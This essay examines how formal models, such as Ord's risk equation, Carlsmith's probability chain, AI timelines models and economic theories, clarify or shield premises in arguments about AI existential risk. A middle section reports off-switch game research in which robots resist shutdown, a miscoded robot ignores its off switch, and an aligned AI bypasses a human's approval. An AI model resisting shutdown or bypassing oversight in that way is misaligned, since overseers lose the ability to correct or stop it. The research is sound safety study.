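# How formal models shape who can challenge arguments about AI risk

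## What a formal model is and what it takes to challenge one

A formal model describes a situation in symbols or code, so that conclusions can be derived by proof or computation. Economists use formal models to study markets, and climate scientists use them to project temperatures. Researchers also use them to argue about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Defenders of this use say that a model lets critics see exactly what to dispute in an argument. Others worry that the mathematics distracts readers from doubtful claims about the world, so that few readers check them.

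80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview from 2020, contains a very small model of this kind. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice, and Ord is a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future. In plain words, the argument is that humanity may well build something more intelligent than itself this century, and that if it does, it might lose control of its own future. Ord put a number on each half. Write B for "humanity builds such a thing within a hundred years" and L for "humanity loses control of its future". Then:

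P(B and L) = P(B) × P(L given B) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The formal version replaces vague words with numbers. "May well" becomes 50%, and "might" becomes 20%, which applies only if the machine is built. A sceptic who puts the total at 2% now has to say which numbers they dispute. They might keep Ord's 50% but lower the 20% to 4% because they trust people to stay in control. Or they might keep the 20% but lower the chance of building the machine to 10% because they doubt the technology. Different evidence would change their mind in each case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI systems' estimates with those of human experts, whose answers to the same survey question ranged from 0% to 100%. Because these answers are only totals, they don't show which claims the experts disagree about.

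Ord added that 2% was not all that different from 10%, since much the same actions would make sense at either figure. A premise is decisive if denying it changes the conclusion, so a premise can be decisive for one conclusion and not for another. The 20% is decisive for the size of the risk but, on Ord's view, not for what to do about it, at least if the true figure is no lower than 4%.

The equation leaves out Ord's reasons for his numbers. He based the 50% on his knowledge of the field and on surveys in which typical AI experts, and the public, gave about that figure. He based the 20% on the fact that people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult. The equation also leaves out the causal claim behind the worry, that humans control the planet because of their intelligence and their ability to work together, so something more intelligent could displace them.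 L does not stand for extinction, which Ord was careful not to predict, though a reader who sees the 10% on its own could easily think it does.

Arguments in ordinary prose also have hidden premises, which a critic has to find. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated nearly all their factual claims, but left out about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgments. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, so they disagreed partly over the kinds of claims that speakers often leave out. The models reconstructed the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and human coders checked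 these reconstructions for only thirty speakers.

### Four kinds of model

Four kinds of formal model are common in the debate about AI risk.

- Theorems about idealized agents prove what a perfectly consistent decision maker would do, and their users then apply the result to future AI.
- Multiplied probabilities split one prediction into a chain of premises, each conditional on those before it, as when Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached a total of about 5% from six premises (a year later it was over 10%).
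- Simulations run equations forward from many different sets of inputs; the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts in this way when AI will take over coding, and then research, at an AI company.
- Expected-value comparisons multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability, and favour the action with the best total.

Expected-value comparisons and many of the theorems use expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' values to the agent, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the walker leaves it at home, getting wet has a value of 0 and staying dry with free hands has a value of 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.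 Carrying the umbrella means being dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a value of 5, so the walker should take it.

If the values change to 2 for wet, 8 for dry and free, and 4 for dry and encumbered, the order of preference stays the same. But leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the better choice is to leave it. A critic can therefore accept the forecast and the ranking of outcomes and still reverse the recommendation by disputing how much better one outcome is than another.

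An expected-value calculation often replaces personal value with something countable, such as lives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg did this in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They took the destruction of the Earth to be at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, so a probability p of destruction was at least as bad as the certain loss of 6.5 billion × p lives. A one-in-a-million chance was therefore at least as bad as the certain loss of 6,500 lives.

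### Where a critic can attack

The derivation is the chain of steps from premises to conclusion, and a critic attacks it by finding a mistake in the proof, the arithmetic or the code. Such mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues estimated from several studies that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations, even though the sums are simple and lives depend on them. They also cited audits of working spreadsheets with error rates of around 88%. An error like this is the least contentious flaw a critic can find, because anyone with the training can confirm it, whatever they think about AI.

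Parameters are the numbers that go into a model, and the structure is the set of equations or steps that uses them. Changing either one to see how far the conclusion moves is called a sensitivity analysis. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a research note by Thomas Kwa for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and pointed out that one of them could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Choosing a value for this parameter therefore amounts to a structural choice between steady exponential growth and growth that keeps speeding up.

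Kwa then challenged the structure by building a rival model with eight parameters and no time horizon. Its median date for the automation of 99% of AI research and development was late 2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This somewhat weakens the objection that the larger model is too complex, but it doesn't answer objections to what the two models have in common. In both, more computing power and better algorithms increase the share of research work done by AI, and Kwa listed the rate of that increase as one of two key uncertainties. Structure can also matter more than data. The AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model had moved its median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, more than the new evidence had.

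A bridging premise is a claim about the world that links a model's symbols to real things, and the mathematics cannot establish it. Models of all kinds need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water to measure its resistance. They cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the real ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is nonlinear and takes a separate study to work out.

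In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model must contain before it can bear on an argument for extinction. They imagined Alice, who has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon, and Bob, who objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle their dispute, however exact the rest of its physics. Likewise, a model in which an AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" cannot show whether a real AI would do harm, because the modeller has already decided what counts as harm. Kovarik and colleagues listed several conditions that a model must meet, including that the AI can take apart nearly anything in its surroundings and that some outcomes represent human extinction. Each condition makes the model more complicated, and they suspected that a model that met them all might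 be too hard for anyone to solve. If they are right, simple models are easy to check but only weakly connected to the real world, and strengthening that connection leaves fewer people able to check the mathematics.

Applying a formal model to real AI can also fail because one word has two meanings. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises this objection about "goal-directed". Companies have reasons to want AI that is goal-directed in the sense that it usually gets a job done, but the argument for disaster depends on a much stronger sense, in which the AI always chooses whatever maximizes some fixed measure of value. That would give it a reason to seize anything useful. Grace suggested that an AI could instead behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without any drive to rearrange the world for Walmart's sake. A theorem about perfect maximizers may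 therefore be correct but not apply to the systems that companies build.

Some critics doubt a whole argument without being able to say where it fails. Ord and colleagues showed how to put that doubt into numbers. A published probability is really the probability of the catastrophe, X, given that the argument, A, is sound. The full figure is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

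Suppose a safety report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's estimate had been 10%, such a small chance of error would have made almost no difference. But arguments about future AI are much more likely to be flawed than that. A critic might think there is a 40% chance that Ord's two-step argument is unsound, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, which would lower the overall estimate from 10% to 6.4%. This critic may well be reasonable, but hasn't identified a specific flaw for Ord to address.

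### What stands in a critic's way

The most obvious barrier is the skill to follow the mathematics or the code. Kwa, who works on such forecasts professionally, found the AI Futures Model "very complex". Yet the skill a critic needs is not always mathematical. Before the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, began running, physicists calculated the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter, in an argument of around 30 steps. Part of their reassurance was that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth. Ord and colleagues recount that the machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When they redid the estimate, the risk was still tiny. The original error was in reasoning about evidence, and expertise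 in particle physics had not been enough to catch it.

A critic may understand every equation in a model and still lack the evidence to judge its inputs. Kwa's model, for example, includes an estimate of the share of AI research work that AI could already do in January 2026. Kwa put it between 25% and 50%, called the model's inputs "basically educated guesses", and suggested that asking employees of AI companies could improve the estimate. Outsiders can dispute an openly stated guess on fairly equal terms with insiders. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data, and lets readers change the others on its website. But when an input comes from a company's internal records, outsiders can only decide whether to trust it.

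A critic also needs standing, meaning that people will listen. Someone with the skill and evidence to publish a correct objection may still see the people who built and read the model carry on as before. Carlsmith acknowledged one way this can happen. He talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not easily correct. Sceptics' social circles may distort their thinking too. An objection from outside a group may arrive late, or sound ignorant because it doesn't use that group's vocabulary.

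These barriers affect the four points of attack unequally. Skill matters most for challenging the derivation, and evidence matters most for challenging the parameters. Disputing a bridging premise may require no mathematics, only knowledge of how AI systems or companies behave, but modellers may be least inclined to listen to the people who have that knowledge.

This suggests that a model clarifies a dispute if critics can name the premise they reject and show how the conclusion then changes. It shields a premise from challenge if people believe the conclusion because of the mathematics and don't examine the premise. Ord's equation helps a critic who rejects one of its two numbers, because the critic can quickly work out the new total. It is less helpful to a critic who denies that greater intelligence brings control, because that critic can only lower the 20%, which looks the same as optimism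 about engineering. Precise wording also matters. Carlsmith warned that, because some of his premises were vague, two people arguing over the same one might mean different things by it.

The same model can clarify one premise while shielding another from challenge, or clarify a premise for specialists while shielding it from challenge by everyone else. Difficulty alone does not count as shielding, because an obscure theorem doesn't protect a premise if it persuades nobody. Showing that a model shields a premise requires evidence about why people accepted the conclusion, and some of the best evidence is what they did after a critic attacked the premise.

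## The view that formal models open arguments to challenge

Economists have argued for decades about whether formal models help or hinder criticism. Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard University, defends models in *Economics Rules* (2015) by arguing that mathematics makes a claim clear to everyone who can read it. Scholars still disagree about what Karl Marx, John Maynard Keynes and Joseph Schumpeter meant, because they wrote mainly in words, but not about what Paul Samuelson or Kenneth Arrow meant, because they wrote their theories as equations. Rodrik also wrote in his lecture slides *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?* (2014) that even when the evidence is too weak to choose between two models, "we can agree on what we disagree on".

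One of his examples is the minimum wage. In a competitive labour market, no employer is big enough to affect the going wage, so if the law raises it, employers hire fewer people. But an employer that dominates a town may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so it hires fewer people to keep wages down. A legal minimum removes that reason to hire less, so employment can rise. A review of the book from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, explains that each model's assumption about employers is critical, because the conclusion fails if the assumption is unrealistic. Economists who disagree about the policy can therefore investigate how much power local employers have over wages.

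Rodrik also claims that models let junior people correct senior ones. In 2013 three economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one of them a graduate student, redid a famous study of public debt and growth by two Harvard professors, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Rodrik (2013) reported that they found a fairly minor spreadsheet error and some questionable choices of method. High debt still went with low growth, but the evidence for a danger threshold at 90% of GDP was weak. Rodrik concludes that "because models enable the highlighting of error, in economics anyone can do it". The study was statistical, though, so the example mainly shows that outsiders can correct a calculation if they can rerun it.

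He doesn't think economists always live up to this ideal. *Economics Rules* describes economists as a guild that discounts outsiders' objections because outsiders don't understand the models. Its members can list every assumption behind a result, but often can't say whether the model fits Bolivia better than Thailand. In an interview with the British magazine Prospect, Rodrik said that economists' biggest mistake in giving policy advice is to be less rigorous about the bridging premise, which links the model to the real world, than they are inside the model. Rodrik blames economists and not their models, but a defence of models that sets aside how people use them would be hard to test.

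### Ideas that nobody could model

The economist Paul Krugman argues that ideas without models tend to disappear. His example in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* is a theory about why poor countries stay poor, which was influential in the 1940s and 1950s. In this theory, modern factories have to pay higher wages than traditional workshops, and they only make a profit if they can sell a lot. But the market is only big enough if many other factories are already paying those wages. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who set out the idea in 1943, therefore called for a "Big Push", in which many industries modernise at once.

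The theory depended on economies of scale, meaning that each unit costs less to make as output grows. Until the mid-1970s, economists could model a whole economy only if it was made up of small competing firms, but economies of scale favour big firms. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, the theory seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model of it.

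Krugman gives a simplified version, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose an economy makes many goods and has 100 workers for each. With traditional methods, a worker makes one unit, which sells for 1, and earns a wage of 1. A modern factory needs 30 workers to run at all, plus half a worker for each unit, and must pay a higher wage, w. It can't charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut it.

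- If one factory modernises alone, it still sells only 100 units. It needs 30 + 50 = 80 workers, so it makes a profit only if 80w is less than 100, which means a wage below 1.25.
- If every industry modernises together, 100 workers make (100 − 30) / 0.5 = 140 units of each good, and higher incomes pay for the extra units. Each factory makes a profit if 100w is less than 140, which means a wage below 1.4.

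At a wage of 1.3, a lone factory loses 4 by modernising, but every factory gains 10 if they all modernise together. The country can therefore stay poor even though everyone in it is rational. At wages below 1.25, factories modernise without any push, and at wages above 1.4, no push will work. Krugman says the verbal version made the trap sound like something that must be true, whereas in the model it is something that might be true. A sceptic who doubts that a particular country is in the trap can tell from the model what to measure.

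Krugman admits that modelling also made economists ignore what they could not yet model. He compares them to European mapmakers, who in the fifteenth century filled in the interior of Africa from travellers' reports, some true and some absurd. As standards rose, mapmakers stopped accepting second-hand reports, and real cities and rivers disappeared from the maps along with the mythical creatures. Economists went through something similar between the 1940s and the 1970s. They wrote many papers on Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour, which had weak evidence but was easy to model. Krugman advises modellers to look for good ideas among people who don't write models, though he adds that, strangely, he can't think of any.

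Krugman still thinks the insistence on models is basically right, but his history gives the other side some support. The model that revived the Big Push idea took three pages and two equations, and it appeared 46 years after the idea. For much of that time, economists didn't take a good argument seriously because it wasn't stated as a formal model. Krugman's explanation for the field's decline is also open to dispute. Albert Hirschman, a leading development economist who rejected formal modelling, blamed the decline on attacks from both neoclassical economists and neo-Marxists.

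### What a model of extinction would need

Some arguments about AI may now lack a formal model, as the Big Push argument in economics did before 1989. Kovarik and colleagues examined the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They took no position on whether the claim is true, and it concerns an AI of unlimited power, which may never exist. They based their conditions for a useful model on the four steps of one argument for the claim.

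| Step in the argument | What a model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People will specify any goal imperfectly, because ideas such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. | Human concerns that are not basic elements of the model | A perfect simulation of the world, except that its humans care only about one variable |
| A flawed goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. | Surroundings that the AI can change or dismantle | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
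| Extreme disruption kills humans, who depend on their environment. | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions fail, because a powerful AI can act through others, build copies or tools, attack the restriction itself, or do something unforeseen. | At least one of these ways out | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game Minecraft |

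Critics on both sides can use this list. They can object when a worried author cites the model with actions labelled "help" and "harm", or when a sceptic cites as reassurance a model that can't represent extinction. A sceptic can also use the list to find which step to deny. Someone who believes that restrictions can hold even against a very powerful AI rejects the fourth step and can accept the other three.

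The conditions become hard to meet together once they include a requirement that a team of outstanding experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. Some forms of poker meet this requirement. The real world, like a perfect simulation of it, meets all the other conditions but not this one. Kovarik and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could solve a model that met the full list. Testing the argument by experiment instead might mean building the dangerous AI, so current scientific methods could fail to reveal a real danger. However, they did not prove that a simple model is impossible, and they suggested splitting the question into parts that researchers can model separately.

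### The off-switch game

One such part is whether an AI would let people switch it off. Almost any goal seems to give an AI a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this worry into a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

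A simple version of the game has two possible outcomes and a human who errs at a fixed rate, much like a version in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot's expected utilities are then:

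- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. If the human errs a quarter of the time, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, deferring is worth less:

0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−20) = 4.5 − 2 = 2.5

This is still better than acting or switching off, and it stays better until the human errs about 43% of the time.

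Now suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10. It expects 10 from acting and only 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 from deferring, since it thinks the human will block a good action a quarter of the time. It therefore ignores the human and causes a loss of 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved both points in general. If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concluded, for a different version of the game, that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

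"The Off-Switch Game" notes that deference isn't always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The paper also names two gaps in its model. First, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human, although a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Second, the paper leaves for later work what happens when the robot's model of the situation is wrong.

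### Carey's objection and what followed

Ryan Carey took up that last question within a year, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The paper builds on the same approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns what a human wants from what the human does. Carey accepted the theorem but rejected one premise, that the robot starts with an accurate description of what the human might want.

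In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. The robot learns about θ from the human's instructions, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. If so, the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells the robot about θ will persuade it to choose the safe alternative.

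Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey a shutdown instruction either. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the human loses 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since the best possible result in any case is 2, the human would be better off without the robot. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

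People want an off switch mainly in case something else goes wrong, so an assumption that nothing has gone wrong matters a great deal. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously, and thought it feasible to describe one in the same framework. The dispute was therefore about how much of the robot's design must be free of errors before uncertainty makes the robot safe.

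Later authors worked through the other premises in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original paper's assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows whether the available code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

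| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which yields an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An AI with exactly the human's goals therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. If the AI could tell the human everything it had seen, it could go back to always deferring. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more of the information, but not all of it, makes the AI defer less.

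*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) returned to human error with the example of an AI assistant that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants, but if the chance that it doesn't is more than about 1.2%, the assistant does better not to ask. The better choice in the simple game above also depends on the numbers. If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises from 60% to 90%, acting is worth 7 and deferring to the human who errs a quarter of the time is worth 6.25.

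Designers made the robot uncertain because they couldn't write down human values correctly. But Neth concludes that whether it defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. The paper ends by noting that the theorems can guide the search for solutions, since a designer who wants a different result has to give up one of the conditions.

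Russell, who co-wrote the original off-switch paper, has revised his position in print. According to Neth, Russell's 2019 book treated the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". Five years later he co-wrote a paper with Garber and colleagues that calls the assumption of a fully informed human a "major limitation" of the original results. By 2026 a newcomer could state the result's conditions as common knowledge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists them as well-calibrated uncertainty, a human whose decisions are informative enough, and the lack of any other source of the same information.

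This is good evidence that a model can help specialists criticise each other, but the conditions were favourable. The model is small, and no company's plans or public warning depended on the result. The critics also concentrated on premises that the model represents with symbols. Neth remarks that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, and then sets the worry aside. The whole line of work relies on such a correspondence to apply to real AI, but the critics gave it much less attention than the human's error rate.

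### Arguments in prose and parable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case without a formal model in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which uses parables, analogies and a fictional scenario. Reviewers easily found premises to reject. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the argument depends on AI improving very suddenly, and that the book does little to show it will.

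It was harder to agree on whether the argument needs that premise. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, replied to Collier that it doesn't. Readers have to judge what the book's argument depends on, whereas Carey could settle the same kind of question about the off-switch game by changing one sign and recalculating. But Yudkowsky and Soares could discuss persuasion, new technology and extinction together in prose, which nobody has yet done in a solvable model. The reviewers also knew the debate well, so a newcomer might not find the premises as easily.

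### What the view predicts

If formal models open arguments to challenge, disputes about them should narrow over time, as critics name a particular premise, both sides agree on what follows if it is false, and the authors then change the model or claim less for it. The same should hold for larger and more contentious models, such as Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, or the forecasting model published with the *AI 2027* scenario partly so that others could criticise it. It would count against the view if authors kept a conclusion after losing the premise behind it, or if the most important objections concerned something the model did not represent.

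## The view that formal models protect weak premises

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for a mathematical theory of growth, agrees with Rodrik that equations can make a claim precise, but he thinks some economists use them to avoid being precise. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), he called this style "mathiness". Like good theory, it mixes words and symbols, but it doesn't closely connect the words to the symbols, or the theory to anything people can measure. Readers who trust the mathematics may accept a claim that it doesn't support.

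### Words that come loose from the mathematics

Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. In that theory, "capital" is a variable in the equations, a figure in the national accounts, and machines and buildings that anyone can look at, so a critic who doubts the theory knows what to measure.

In 2010, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott published a growth model with an input called "location", which has no unit. Paul Romer objected that it refers to nothing a person could observe. McGrattan and Prescott asserted without explanation that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an extra retiree of 70 adds as much location as an extra child of five, and nothing in the equations settles the question. Critics can't show that the assumption is false, because nobody has specified what would count as evidence against it.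 The word still sounds meaningful, partly because other economists had already given it an exact meaning in models with different equations.

A gap can also open between a theorem and the sentence that describes it. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll proved in 2014 that growth settles at a positive rate if there is no upper limit to what people know at the start. Since that is hard to believe, they offered another version, in which knowledge starts out limited but new knowledge arrives extremely rarely. They called the two versions "observationally equivalent". A toy example shows the problem. Suppose growth is zero until a new idea arrives and 2% a year from then on, and the chance of an arrival in any year is β. The expected growth rate after T years is:

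2% × (1 − (1 − β)^T)

For any fixed β, however small, this approaches 2% as T grows, but at any fixed date it approaches zero as β shrinks. If β is one in a million, expected growth after a century is 0.0002%. An economy that met the original assumption would be growing at close to its long-run rate by then, so anyone could tell the two apart. Lucas and Moll had taken the limits in the order that gave the convenient answer. Romer and others told them about the problem, but they kept the passage, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it. Romer could use the mathematics to locate the error exactly, as Rodrik would expect, but that wasn't enough to get it corrected.

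Even a well-defined term can hide a premise. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman used the formula W/Y = s/g, where W/Y is the ratio of a country's wealth to its yearly income, s is the share of income that people save, and g is the growth rate. If people save 10% and growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, the ratio doubles, from about 3.3 to 6.7. But the formula counts saving only after people have paid to replace worn-out buildings and machines, and doubling wealth doubles the amount they must replace. If 3% of wealth wears out each year, the share of total income, before replacement costs are subtracted, that people must set aside for replacement and saving rises from 18% to 25%. If that share stayed at 18%, the ratio of wealth to total income would rise by only a third. Anyone who knows some algebra can work this out, but a reader who sees only the phrase "a fixed saving rate" has little reason to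 try.

Romer explains why readers miss such things by analogy with the market for used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the market fills with bad ones. Readers of papers have a similar problem, because checking a proof, and checking that its words match its symbols, takes a lot of work. They will do this work if few papers waste their time. Once too many papers do, readers stop checking, authors have less reason to get the mathematics right, and eventually only mathiness is left.

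Romer cited a proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas as evidence that economists had already stopped checking the math. The proof requires a certain fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implies that it is more than 1. Romer considered this an honest mistake, but no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it before publication.

If the lemons argument is right, readers will eventually stop taking mathematics seriously, and mathematics can only protect a premise from challenge by people who still trust the mathematics. The argument therefore supports the worry about protected premises mainly in cases where specialists have stopped checking but outsiders, such as officials and journalists, haven't yet become suspicious.

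*Mathiness in economics*, a round-up by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports how other economists responded to Romer. Joshua Gans said someone should test whether mathiness is spreading, since anecdotes can't establish it. Chris House defended loose mathematics on side issues, but not on a paper's central claims. Noah Smith thought the problem went well beyond the papers Romer had named, because many equations in macroeconomics match nothing anyone can measure.

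Romer replied that he was "for precision and clarity". He had already argued that two of his targets, Michele Boldrin and David Levine, would have caught a false claim if they had written it out as a formal argument instead of asserting it in words. He also thinks that vague, evocative language suits political factions better than exact language does. His remedy for mathiness is mathematics with tighter links to words and evidence, and he doesn't suggest going back to prose. Prose can hide premises too, as Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews about AI.

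### Models that become "only a model" when challenged

Weak premises can also survive in a model whose mathematics is correct. In *Chameleons*, the Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer (2020) describes models built on assumptions with doubtful links to the real world, whose conclusions people apply to the real economy anyway. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account, in which such a model begins as a "bookshelf model" whose terms seem to refer to real things and whose assumptions aren't so unrealistic that readers dismiss it at once.

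Suppose an economist writes a model in which a bank's failure harms only its owners, and proves that banks should borrow nearly all the money they lend. A lobbyist cites the proof to oppose a law that would limit borrowing. A critic objects that bank failures harm many other people. The lobbyist replies that this is only a model and that every model simplifies, then cites it again at the next hearing. The lobbyist is using the result as policy advice but answering objections as if it were only a theoretical exercise.

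Pfleiderer blames several excuses for this, including the claims that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions and that all models deserve equal standing until someone has tested them conclusively. He proposes a "reality filter", in which people compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before using it for policy. People who rely on poorly grounded models need not be dishonest. Stark (2023), in *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain*, observes that people may use models with little connection to their subject because the models are convenient, customary or familiar.

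*Chameleon models in economics*, a reply to Pfleiderer, argues that economists should test such models rigorously against data wherever possible, rather than reject them in advance because of their assumptions. This is good advice for models of inflation or employment, since new data arrive every month. It is much less useful for models of something that has never happened, such as human extinction, because critics who are not allowed to question the assumptions have little else to examine.

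### An energy model that returned its inputs

From 1973 to 1980, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, studied how the world could meet its energy needs over the following fifty years. The study took over 225 person-years and cost about $6.5 million. Its two main scenarios, one for high economic growth and one for low, came from a set of linked computer models. The study's leaders drew several "robust" conclusions from these scenarios, one of which implied that the world had to build a nuclear power plant every few days for fifty years.

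Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models, but became worried about them and compared their inputs with their outputs. He found that he could nearly reproduce the scenarios with simple arithmetic on the inputs. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) concluded that the energy projections were opinion and not credible scientific analysis.

The reason is that the energy supply model chose the cheapest mix of energy sources within limits the modellers had set. Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, and the modellers assume that dams can cheaply supply 20 units, that coal power costs 100 per unit, and that a new kind of reactor costs 98. The model will use all the dams and get the other 80 units from reactors, which merely restates the modellers' assumptions. If the reactor's cost rises by 3%, the model will get all 80 units from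 coal instead.

Keepin found both problems in the real study. The fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, played a large part in the scenarios because the modellers had assumed it would be 2% cheaper starting 25 years in the future, though nobody could know costs that far ahead to within 2%. Early tests at the institute had revealed serious problems with robustness, but the final reports didn't cite those tests. Keepin published a longer version in a journal, and the sociologist Brian Wynne published a companion article.

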